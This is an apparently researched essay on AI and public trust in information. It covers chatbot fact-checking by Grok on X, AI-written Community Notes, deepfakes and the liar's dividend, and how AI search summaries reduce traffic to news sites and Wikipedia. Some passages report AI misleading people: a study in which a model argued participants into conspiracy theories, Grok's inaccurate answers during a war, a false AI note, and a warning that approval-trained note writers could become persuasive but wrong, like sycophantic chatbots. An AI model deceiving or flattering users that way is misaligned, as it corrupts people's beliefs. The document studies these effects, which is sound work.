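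This is a small-scale version of the learned distrust that Nguyen describes in echo chambers. Reassuringly, most of the effect remained after the warning, but participants read only one warning, from a researcher. The cousin might hear the same charge every week from people she likes. Company reputations may matter little to most users now, but they could matter more once politicians use them this way.

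### Getting closer to the truth, to each other or to the source

Each of these changes can happen without the others, though researchers and commentators often treat them as one result. Suppose the parent is 80 percent confident that the measles vaccine is safe and the cousin is 20 percent confident. The table gives some invented outcomes.

| What happens | Parent's confidence | Cousin's confidence | Gap |
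|---|---|---|---|
| Before they ask | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| An accurate answer moves both equally | 95 | 35 | 60 |
| An accurate answer moves only the cousin | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| A wrong answer persuades both | 30 | 15 | 15 |

An equal move towards the truth leaves them as far apart as before, while the wrong answer brings them closest together.

In the experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings, conversations with an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs about equally in both parties. Republicans started with stronger beliefs, and the gap between Republican and Democratic believers probably stayed much the same. Believers in both parties did move closer to people who had never believed the theories.

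In the second experiment by He and colleagues, liberals and conservatives both became better at telling true headlines from false ones, but a gap in trust may have opened between them. The two groups had started with similar trust in true stories from Reuters and the Associated Press. After the chatbots they had chosen gave correct verdicts, liberals trusted these stories somewhat more than conservatives did.

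People can also feel closer to the other side without changing what they believe. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue they cared about with a chatbot that played a member of one party. Participants felt warmer towards the other party, and thought its members' views were closer to their own, when the chatbot played an opponent who agreed with them than when it played an ally who agreed. Their own positions on the issue did not measurably change, and most of the effects had disappeared a month later.

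People may accept what a source tells them without being willing to go back to it. In the assassination experiments, talking to the model made people less sure that there was a conspiracy. It didn't measurably increase their trust in the official account of the Trump shooting, perhaps because officials had explained so little, but trust in the official account did rise after the conversations about Kirk. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that their warning made people somewhat less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, even though many had just changed their minds.

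A good experience with a source doesn't show that the source was accurate. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, trust in AI rose slightly more among people whom the model had argued into a conspiracy theory than among those it had argued out of one. Those argued into a conspiracy theory also rated the model's arguments as stronger and found it less adversarial. They did not yet know that it had misled them.

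When people can choose their source, many choose one from their own side. In He and colleagues' second experiment, 89 percent of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64 percent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The first experiment suggests that most would have believed the other chatbot almost as readily. The choice did little harm in the second experiment because the two chatbots mostly gave the same verdicts. If the parent and her cousin chose chatbots that gave conflicting answers about vaccines, their willingness to believe a chatbot would widen their disagreement.

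## What happened when AI became a fact-checker on X

Laboratory studies show that people often believe what a chatbot tells them, but not which chatbot they would ask outside a study or what they would ask about. X provides some evidence on both. Since March 2025, its users have been able to tag Grok and ask whether a post is true. Grok answers in public, so researchers can collect the questions and answers. X also publishes the data behind Community Notes, its older system for correcting posts, which has accepted AI-written notes since September 2025.

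Suppose the parent sees a post on X claiming that the measles vaccine causes autism. She can reply "@grok is this true?", as people did in the argument over the shooting of Renee Good, and will usually get an answer within a few minutes. She can also ask Perplexity, an AI search company whose chatbot has its own account on X. In both cases a single AI system writes the answer, nobody has to approve it, and it appears under her question, where few other people will see it.

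With Community Notes, a volunteer writes a short correction, usually with links to sources, and other volunteers rate it. X shows the note to everyone under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The process often takes hours, and most notes never appear.

### Who asks Grok and who asks Perplexity

For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected English-language fact-check requests that people sent to the two chatbots between February and September 2025. Their figures have changed as they revised the paper. The latest version came out in September 2026 under a new title, and its figures, which Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?*, should replace the earlier ones.

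| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for fact-checks | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts that professional fact-checkers also rated | 100 | 188 |
| How often Grok agreed with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| How often fact-checkers agreed with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |

In the February version, Grok did significantly worse than a second fact-checker would have, but the gap nearly closed in the September version. Grok's two rates may not be quite comparable, since the first is for the account that answers on X and the second is for the model Grok-3.

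Grok therefore seems to disagree with a professional about as often as another professional would. But if professionals agree with each other only 59 percent of the time, many of these posts must have been hard to judge. Agreement also doesn't show who was right. Grok may do worse when news is breaking. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analyzed about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers during the first days of the war.

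The February version also reports that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the opposite was true of Perplexity. The two chatbots agreed on 52.6 percent of the posts they both rated, and on 13.6 percent one called the post true and the other false. If Republicans and Democrats keep using different chatbots, they will sometimes get opposite verdicts on the same post.

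Still, people don't seem to be choosing a chatbot that always takes their side. Democrats and Republicans both asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both chatbots were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate. Many Republicans who asked Grok must have learned that someone on their own side was wrong.

Renault and colleagues then showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded differently. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. In the earlier experiment on warnings about ChatGPT, researchers had to tell people the chatbot was biased against their party. Grok's name alone was enough, probably because many people already have an opinion of Elon Musk.

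### What people ask about and who sees the answer

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on X. In about 18 percent, users asked Grok to verify something, and in another 37 percent they asked for information. More than three-quarters of the users appeared in the sample only once.

Half of Grok's replies got 44 views or fewer, and the typical reply got no likes, reposts or responses. Although the replies are public, most are almost private in practice. If a parent asks Grok about a false post on vaccines, most of the few thousand people who see the post won't see the answer, and a paediatrician who could spot a mistake in it probably won't either.

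Grok and Community Notes also mostly deal with different posts. Of the 69,157 posts that people asked Grok about, only 4.9 percent received a note, even counting notes that X never displayed. The share was about 10 percent for posts that people asked Grok to verify. When X did display a note, someone had usually asked Grok about the post first. The typical displayed note appeared 21 hours after the post, whereas Grok typically answered within three minutes of being asked.

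Wack and Warren looked at what Grok told people who doubted a post. They took a one-in-ten sample of requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true", which gave them 47,899. After removing deleted posts and posts that were replies, they studied 29,294 posts. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict of true or false, it judged 51.4 percent to be true.

These are Grok's verdicts, so they could be wrong. Wack and Warren checked a sample of the posts with a Perplexity model. Excluding posts the model could not resolve, its verdicts matched 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. Two models can make the same error, so this is only a partial check. But even if Grok was wrong fairly often, a large share of the posts that people doubted were probably accurate.

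People tend to be too suspicious of true news, and fact-checkers do little about it. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8 percent of the claims in a large collection of professional fact-checks received a verdict of "true". Community Notes cannot confirm a true post, because X's rules allow only notes that call a post misleading. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes saying that posts in the sample were *not* misleading, and raters found these helpful more often than notes that criticised a post, but X displayed none of them. A parent who doubts an accurate post about vaccine safety can therefore get confirmation from Grok but not from Community Notes.

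### How the Community Notes algorithm works

If X displayed every note that most raters liked, the larger political side could publish whatever it wanted. X instead uses a *bridging algorithm*, which looks for notes whose popularity does not depend on raters' politics. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a paper written partly by X employees, give its central formula. The algorithm predicts each rating as

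predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

An actual rating counts as 1 if the rater found the note helpful, 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The terms are:

- **μ, the overall mean:** how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- ***i*ᵤ, the rater's intercept:** how generous this rater is compared with others.
- ***f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ, the rater's factor times the note's factor:** how well the note suits this rater's point of view. If both numbers have the same sign, the predicted rating goes up, and if they have opposite signs, it goes down.
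- ***i*ₙ, the note's intercept:** the approval that is left once the other terms have explained as much as they can.

The algorithm searches for the values that best fit millions of real ratings. It has no information about anyone's politics, only about which raters have tended to agree. But *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that left-leaning raters get negative factors and right-leaning raters get positive ones. A note becomes eligible for display when its intercept is above 0.4, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025).

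For example, suppose 80 left-leaning raters, each with a factor of −1, and 20 right-leaning raters, each with a factor of +1, rate two notes on the vaccine post. One note mocks the author as a typical Republican crank and links to a study. The other just says what the large studies found. Let μ be 0.2 and every rater's intercept be 0. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Note | Helpful, left-leaning raters | Helpful, right-leaning raters | Helpful, all raters | Note's factor | Note's intercept | Displayed? |
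|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocking | 95% | 15% | 79% | −0.4 | 0.35 | No |
| Plain | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |

For the mocking note, the predictions fit the ratings if 0.2 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0.95 for raters on the left and 0.2 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 0.15 for raters on the right. Solving these gives an intercept *i*ₙ of 0.35 and a factor *f*ₙ of −0.4. The mocking note fails even though it has more supporters than the plain note, which passes, because shared politics explains much of the mocking note's support.

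The real algorithm also pulls every note's intercept towards zero, and the effect is largest for notes with few ratings. If the pull has the weight of five ratings (another invented figure), the plain note's intercept after *n* ratings is 0.5 × *n*/(*n* + 5), which doesn't reach 0.4 until the note has 20 ratings. This keeps a note from being shown just because three friends liked it, but it also hides good notes that few people have rated. Of the notes written since the start of 2024, X's records list 9.4 percent as helpful and 87.1 percent as still needing more ratings.

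The intercept measures approval across a political divide, not truth. An accurate note about vaccines would fail, as the mocking note did, if nearly all right-leaning raters rejected it. The algorithm could also miss a divide that doesn't follow party lines. Distrust of federal vaccine guidance is about equally common among Democrats and Republicans, so one left–right number per rater may poorly predict how the parent and her cousin would rate a note on this subject.

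### What happened when AI began writing the notes

X now lets developers connect AI systems that write Community Notes. These notes are labeled as AI-written and go to the same human raters as all other notes. Li and colleagues argue that people trust Community Notes because of who rates the notes, not who writes them, so AI could write more of them without reducing that trust.

Li and Bakker tested this by running their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web and X for evidence, decided whether there was enough to justify a note, and wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. The notes were rated by 42,521 people. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right rated the AI notes higher than the human ones on average. The advantage was about 10 percentage points among centrists and smaller among people with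 stronger political leanings, especially on the right.

Yet X displayed only 13 percent of the AI notes, compared with 18 percent of the human ones. Li and Bakker think this was largely because the AI notes came later. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note at once. The typical AI note therefore got 22 ratings and the typical human note 51, and the algorithm holds back notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the notes' scores, or intercepts, using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference.

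A study of all the AI writers on X seems to contradict the display rates, but it compares notes on different posts. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a report from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, found that X displayed 18.0 percent of AI notes and 8.9 percent of human notes between September 2025 and March 2026. AI writers worked on posts that users had already flagged, where raters were more likely to want a note. Also, 17.6 percent of human notes said that a post was not misleading, and X never displays those. Leaving them out raises the human rate to about 10.9 percent, which closes only a small part of the gap.

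Raters' reasons suggest that the AI writers' main strength is their tone. When people rejected a human note, they called it argumentative or biased 33 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for AI notes. They called rejected notes incorrect about 32 percent of the time for both. The most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need one.

AI's share of the displayed notes has grown quickly. Indicator, a publication about online deception, put it at 11 percent in December 2025 and about 18 percent in early January 2026. According to the tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, it peaked at almost 59 percent on May 5, 2026, and has since averaged 53.6 percent over a week. The tracker counts "collaborative" notes separately. For these, a contributor asks for a note, AI drafts it, and contributors suggest improvements, according to Engadget's *X's latest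 Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. AI therefore helps write more of the notes than the tracker's AI share indicates.

Very few people control the bots that write notes. Indicator found that eight bots were producing about half of the notes, and described the people behind them as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers." Human authorship was already uneven, with the top 1 percent of authors writing 36 percent of the helpful notes since 2024. But eight bots that rely on similar models and search results may well make the same mistakes, while the many people in that 1 percent could make different ones.

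### Why people wrote fewer notes after Grok arrived

People who can ask Grok may see less reason to write a Community Note. Indicator reports on a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used the three months before Grok's introduction to estimate what Community Notes activity would have been without it. In the three months after, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings were all below the estimate, and the differences were statistically significant. Renault and colleagues also found a large drop in notes. They suggest that people may be using AI instead of Community Notes, but say their evidence doesn't show that Grok caused the drop.

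Several other explanations are possible. Contributors were already losing interest before Grok arrived. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 40 percent of people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023 were still writing a year later, compared with 34 percent of those who started in the first half of 2024. The share of notes that raters found helpful had also been falling since May 2024. A trend based on three months of data can easily miss changes like these. In May 2025, while Grok was still new, a fault briefly stopped X from showing any notes, and contributions fell to 57 percent of their usual level.

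There was also no comparable group of X users without Grok. If asking Grok directly replaced writing notes, posts that attracted many Grok questions might attract fewer notes than similar posts. Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between the number of questions and either requests for notes or notes that X displayed. This is some evidence against a direct effect, but it doesn't rule out that people who got into the habit of asking Grok stopped contributing altogether. Indicator reports that the average number of people writing notes in Japanese grew by 8 percent in 2025 while the programme as a whole shrank, so the effect may also depend on the community.

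AI note writers could also drive people away, but they don't seem to have done so yet. Purnell found that people wrote about 60,000 notes in September 2025 and 69,000 in February 2026, while AI notes rose from 93 to about 8,100. But Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues say that X still displays far fewer human notes than it did at earlier peaks. People may not keep writing notes for years if bots write most of the ones X displays.

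### How Grok and Community Notes do on the three tests

Community Notes is more widely accepted than Grok. X displays a note only after raters from both sides approve it, and they have approved notes written by AI. The two parties tend to ask different chatbots, though, and they respond differently to a fact-check when they know it comes from Grok. An AI system's work therefore seems to win broader acceptance when people from both sides judge it first. However, the raters are volunteers and may be more open to correction than the cousin is.

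It is harder to say which is more accurate, because most studies of notes measure whether people found them helpful. The best direct evidence is a study cited by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, in which medical professionals judged 97 percent of 205 notes about covid vaccines and related subjects to be accurate. But that study dates from 2024, before AI wrote any notes. Li and colleagues warn that AI writers could learn to produce notes that are persuasive but wrong. They propose training models on raters' reactions. This resembles the training on approval that makes chatbots sycophantic, except that the model would have to please both sides at once. That would discourage partisan falsehoods, but not mistakes that both sides found plausible.

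Raters do catch some mistakes. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) describes an AI note that called President Trump a "private citizen" during his second term, which raters kept off the site. They also never approved an AI note that falsely claimed an MSNBC video of an October 2025 protest in Boston was from 2017, but screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz posted the claim before deleting it. The bot later acknowledged its error. Grok's coverage is far better, because it answers most people who ask, while X displayed a note on only 3.3 percent of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample.

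Community Notes' clearest advantage over Grok is that its mistakes are easier to correct. Everyone sees the same note under a post, anyone who qualifies as a contributor can propose a better one, and X can remove a displayed note if later ratings lower its score. X also publishes the ratings and the code, so outsiders can recalculate a result they doubt. Someone who finds a mistake in a Grok reply can object under it, but the objection won't necessarily change Grok's answer to the next person. Wack and Warren found that only 30 percent of Grok's answers named or linked to a source, while 60 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, which gives readers little to check.

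This advantage depends on people having the time and independence to rate notes well. About 605,000 people write or rate at least one note in a month, but most notes still don't get enough ratings, and bots can add more notes at almost no cost. Raters may also use AI to decide whether a note is right. If a rater asks Grok to check an AI-written vaccine note, Grok and the AI that wrote the note could both have taken the same wrong figure from the same page.

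## Whether fakes and suspicion of AI weaken trust in genuine evidence

AI can also weaken trust in evidence that it had no part in making. Suppose someone leaks a genuine recording of a manager at a vaccine company talking about hiding a side effect. Ten years ago the company would have had trouble explaining it away. Now it can say that AI made the recording, and the parent, who knows that such fakes exist, may not know whether it's real. She could have similar doubts about a photograph from a war, or even an email from her paediatrician.

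### Recordings as a backstop

Rini (2020) argued in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings help people trust each other's word in two ways. The obvious one is that recordings expose false statements. President Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up. In 1974 he had to hand over a tape of himself ordering the CIA to interfere in the FBI's investigation, and he resigned within weeks.

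Rini thinks the other way matters more. People speak more carefully about public events because they know that someone may have recorded them. After firing FBI director James Comey in 2017, President Trump hinted that he might have "tapes" of their conversations, but a month later he said he had none. Rini thinks the hint backfired. Comey knew about Nixon's tapes, so he had good reason to suspect that Trump was recording him and to describe their conversations truthfully.

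Rini worries more that people will learn to doubt every recording than that they will believe fakes. In Rini's view, after a few public arguments over whether a recording is real, liars will have less to fear from being recorded, and everyone's word about public events will deserve less trust. This could happen even if the fakes fooled nobody. In late 2018, after Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had a stroke, his opponents claimed that a video of him was a deepfake. The video was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

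People have known about doctored photographs for decades without losing trust in each other's word, but Rini argues that fake video is a greater threat because video is more gripping than photographs, AI can produce fakes in bulk, and people now use video to check doubtful photographs. She also points out that AI makes it easier to support a challenged fake with more fakes. In 2016 a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm, and the campaign said that no camera had captured it. Reporters then found two videos of it, shot from different angles. They were convincing partly because hardly anyone then could have faked two matching videos so quickly.

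Habgood-Coote argues, partly in reply to Rini, that viewers have always relied on the people and norms behind a recording. He compares a camera to a thermometer, whose user relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it. He also doubts that people need one kind of evidence separate from testimony, because they can check several sources against each other.

Invented numbers can help compare these views. Suppose that if the manager really talked about hiding the side effect, there is a 50 percent chance that a recording will surface, and that if he didn't, there is a 0.5 percent chance that someone will release a convincing fake. A recording then makes the odds that he said it 100 times higher. If AI makes such fakes ten times as common, a recording makes the odds only 10 times higher. A parent who first thought the two possibilities equally likely would then be about 91 percent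 sure after hearing the recording, rather than about 99 percent.

That is a change of degree, as Habgood-Coote says. A second recording from someone else's phone would bring the odds back to 100 to 1, but it would add nothing if anyone able to fake the first could just as easily have faked the second. Rini's worry is therefore most serious when all the recordings could have come from one faker.

### The liar's dividend

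The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term *liar's dividend* for the advantage people gain when they can escape blame by calling genuine evidence fake. A Brennan Center essay explains that, on this theory, teaching the public about deepfakes makes such lies more believable.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the idea in five experiments with 15,287 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Participants saw a true story about one of four politicians, two from each party, who had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then read a statement the researchers had written in which the politician called the story fake. One version appealed to people's uncertainty about what is true, and the other blamed political opponents. A control group saw no response.

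Among people who read the story as text, the first version raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. Even people from the opposing party became somewhat more favourable to the politician.

These claims mostly failed when people had watched the politician on video. They raised support in only one of four tests, by 0.14 standard deviations, when the politician blamed opponents in November 2022. An election had just taken place, which may have made people more partisan. The share of people who had not heard of deepfakes had also fallen, from 22 percent in February 2021 to 8 percent. If greater awareness explains the result, video may offer less protection against such claims as people learn more about fakes. The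 tests also predate OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, which launched on September 30, 2025, according to Wihbey (2025) in *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever*.

It is less clear that the politicians benefited because people know about fakes. In the remaining experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared the claim of misinformation with an apology and a plain denial. The claim raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than the apology, but its advantage over the plain denial, 0.06, could have been due to chance. Liars may therefore gain little more from calling a story fake than they have always gained from denying it. But Schiff and colleagues note that plain denials may also work better now than they once did.

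The claims did not measurably lower trust in the media compared with saying nothing. This is only weak evidence against Rini's prediction, because she was worried about repeated public disputes and each participant saw at most a few such claims.

### Footage from the 2026 war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and the fighting spread across the region before a ceasefire took effect on April 8. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* describes how supporters of the Iranian government posted AI-generated images and videos of Iran winning, while opponents posted ones of the state losing control. Many people on X asked Grok which footage was real.

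On the first day, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing 160 children and five staff members. Genuine footage from the school spread online, but several posts claimed it came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker connected with ASL19, began checking the footage within hours and traced key parts of it to the school. Grok repeatedly cited these findings when people asked about the strike. It mentioned Factnameh 3 times on February 27, 147 times on February 28 and 560 times by April 8, in 17 languages.

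At other times Grok failed to recognise manipulated material. ASL19 studied only the replies that mentioned Factnameh, so its figures don't show how often Grok was right about war footage. ASL19 also has an interest in showing that fact-checkers matter to chatbots.

The false claims about the Minab footage didn't depend on AI, since people have long dismissed pictures as old or from somewhere else. But the claims left viewers in the position Rini describes, because someone far away could not tell from the footage alone where the school was. The case also supports Habgood-Coote, because people could still establish where the footage came from, and Grok could then pass on their findings.

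### Messages that people think AI wrote

Suspicion of AI also affects ordinary messages. Suppose the parent emails her paediatrician to ask whether a fever after the measles vaccine is normal, and the reply sounds like ChatGPT. The advice may be correct, but she can't tell whether the doctor wrote, checked or even read it.

Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *The AI-mediated communication dilemma*, argue that using AI in messages tends to lower trust between people online, especially on social media. The lower trust is sometimes justified, but it can be unfair to a writer who, for example, used AI only to correct her English. Readers often can't tell these cases apart. If they trust messages as much as before, they risk being gullible, but if they trust all messages less, they will treat some honest people unjustly. A parent who is unsure about a message from a clinic can partly escape this dilemma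 by phoning the clinic, but she can't do that with most strangers online.

*The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, April 2026) reports an experiment in which 547 people read a work email or a social media post in favour of remote work. Some were told that the sender had written it alone, some that the sender had used AI to help, and some that AI had written it without any oversight. Although the wording was the same in each case, participants found the messages less trustworthy and less authentic when told that AI was involved, and were less willing to rely on the information in them.

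The same participants thought that people should disclose their use of AI. But writers have a reason to hide it, because admitting it loses them trust that they might keep by staying quiet. Sahebi and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Altay and Gilardi, who found that people thought headlines labelled as AI-generated were less accurate, even when they were true and written by humans. People assumed that no human had checked the headlines. That suspicion may be sensible for an unknown website, but here it made readers doubt accurate news.

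*AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments with profiles of Airbnb hosts. People mistrusted hosts whose profiles they thought AI had written, but only when they believed they were looking at a mixture of AI and human writing. This distrust might therefore shrink if nearly everyone used AI to write. At present most people online see such a mixture, and they can wrongly suspect a human writer of using AI.

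### What newspaper readers did after trying to spot fakes

The best evidence on whether people respond sensibly to fakes comes from *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026), a study of 17,199 people, nearly all of them subscribers to the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Each person took one of two quizzes in February and March 2025. Those who had to identify which pictures AI had generated got 28 percent of the answers right, while those who had to identify where real photographs had been taken got 88 percent right.

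Compared with the other quiz, the AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and lowered trust in each source the researchers asked about by roughly 0.05 standard deviations. In an earlier version of the study, from 2025, the fall in trust was 0.1. The table shows trust on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Source | Average trust after the other quiz | Change caused by the AI quiz |
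|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | −0.019 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 |
| *Bild* (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 |

The researchers also tracked how about 6,000 of these people used the newspaper's site. Those who took the AI quiz visited it about 2.5 percent more over the next three days. This effect faded quickly, but after five months about 3 percent of them had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4 percent of those who took the other quiz.

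Campante and colleagues explain how people could trust a newspaper less and still value it more. Suppose, with invented figures, that fakes raise the share of false stories from 5 to 7 percent in a newspaper and from 20 to 40 percent in a social media feed. The newspaper has become less reliable, but its advantage over the feed has grown from 15 to 33 percentage points, so it makes sense for a reader to trust it slightly less and rely on it more.

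If distrust were well placed, trust should fall most in the sources that let the most fakes through, but the ratings in the table don't clearly show this. Trust fell by about the same amount for *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and TikTok, although TikTok's rating was already so low that it could hardly fall further. General suspicion therefore seems to fit what people say about sources better, and it also fits the lower ratings for true headlines labelled as AI-generated. The suspicion was slight, though, and people's choices of what to read looked more like well-placed distrust. People in the experiments by Schiff and colleagues also usually disbelieved politicians who called genuine videos fake.

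It is uncertain how long these effects last or how widely they apply. A February 2026 survey of a different sample of 1,683 people found no significant effect on concern about misinformation or on trust in any of the six sources. The researchers also ran a trial in autumn 2025 with about 150,000 subscribers, some of whom got an article on how to spot deepfake videos. But *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025) lists browsing and subscriptions as the main outcomes, and these can't show whether readers became better at judging what to believe.

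The newspaper's readers also trusted it a great deal before they took any quiz, so when fakes made them worry, they had a good source to go back to. The cousin might likewise go back to her practitioner.

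## Whether AI answers drain the institutions that establish facts

Readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* could respond to fakes by relying more on a newspaper they trusted. That works only while the newspaper can pay its reporters, and some researchers think AI answers are taking away the income and volunteers that trusted sources need.

Suppose measles breaks out in the parent's county. She searches Google for the number of cases and reads the AI summary at the top of the page without opening any links. The number came from a local newspaper, whose reporter got it from the health department and then asked two schools why so few of their pupils had been vaccinated. The newspaper gets part of its income from advertising and earned nothing from her search. If enough readers do the same, it may lay off the reporter, and later summaries will have less reporting to draw on.

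Volunteer projects could suffer similarly. Someone who never opens a Wikipedia article can't correct a mistake in it, and probably won't become an editor or a donor. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, has warned that it could lose volunteers and donors this way, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. The fall in Community Notes submissions after Grok arrived may be another example.

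There is good evidence that AI answers reduce visits to their sources, but much less on whether those sources then establish fewer facts.

### How often people go on to the source

For about twenty years, according to ProMarket, publishers supplied pages and search engines sent them readers. AI summaries use those pages but give many readers no reason to open them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that 50.6 percent of the 61,212 links cited in Google's summaries over 40 days led to pages with visible ads. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers counted social media pages as having no ads.

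The best evidence on visits to websites comes from an experiment in Agarwal and Sen (2026), *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. For some of them, the extension removed Google's AI summaries and moved the other results up. Google produced a summary for about 42 percent of searches. In those searches, people who saw the summary clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary links, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't see it. The summaries therefore cut clicks by 38 percent. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, from the Indian School of Business, gives a later figure of 39.8 percent. Averaged over all searches, the reduction is about ten visits to other websites per hundred searches.

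The summaries reduced visits to publishers' sites but had no measurable effect on clicks on Google's advertisements. People who saw summaries didn't search more often than people who didn't see them, and they were no more satisfied with their searches.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) describes a similar pattern in the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. On pages with an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits and on a link inside the summary in only 1 percent. They clicked on an ordinary result in 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary. This comparison is weaker evidence that summaries reduce clicks, because Google shows them more often for long searches and questions, and people may click less after those searches anyway.

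Chatbots send people to other websites even less often. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed US households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. People visited an outside website in 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1 percent of Google searches. The gap partly reflects different uses, since someone who asks ChatGPT to draft a letter has no source to visit. ChatGPT also sent a smaller share of its referrals than Google did to sites that depend on advertising, and a larger share to reference and academic sites.

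The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 42 percent of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to news sources, close to the 44 percent for search engines and above the 36 percent for social media. The survey's much-quoted figure of 4 percent is easy to misread because it is a share of all respondents across 27 countries and territories, only 9 percent of whom used chatbots for news. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reported it under the heading "Almost nobody clicks through to original sources". The equivalent shares of all respondents are 19 percent for search engines and 17 percent for social media.

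People may overstate how often they click, and 42 percent looks high compared with the browsing records, though those records cover all ChatGPT use, not just news. For now, chatbots are also a minor source of news. In August 2025, 9 percent of US adults got news from them often or sometimes and 75 percent never did, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. Summaries in search results probably reduce visits to publishers more than chatbots do.

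### Separating AI from earlier declines

The Reuters Institute reports that publishers' traffic from search engines fell by 33 percent worldwide and 38 percent in the United States between November 2024 and November 2025. AI summaries spread to many more countries in that period, and the experiment by Agarwal and Sen makes it likely that the summaries caused part of the fall. But the average share of people who called themselves very or extremely interested in news also fell, from 59 percent in 2021 to just under 46 percent in 2026. Google also doesn't show AI summaries for some searches about breaking news.

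Bots designed to look human made the decline in Wikipedia's traffic hard to see. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* explains that such bots caused a surge of visits from Brazil in May 2025. After the Wikimedia Foundation improved its bot detection, it found that human page views were about 8 percent lower than in the same months of 2024. The Foundation blamed AI and social media, but a comparison between two years can't show how much each contributed.

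*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates how Google's AI summaries affected search traffic to Wikipedia. Google made the summaries standard for US users in May 2024 but did not bring them to the European Union until 2025. The paper compares search traffic to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with search traffic to the German versions of the same articles, and does the same for French. By December 2024, English traffic had fallen by 5.5 percent relative to German and 4.8 percent relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month. Only around 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect among people who saw the summaries was probably larger.

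It is less clear that Wikipedia has lost editors as a result. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Lyu and colleagues (2025), which found that articles resembling ChatGPT's answers lost more readers than other articles after ChatGPT's release, but found weaker evidence that people also edited them less. Reddit even seems to have gained activity. Another study they cite found that the numbers of comments and commenters rose in Reddit communities after Google introduced its summaries, perhaps because the summaries often link to Reddit.

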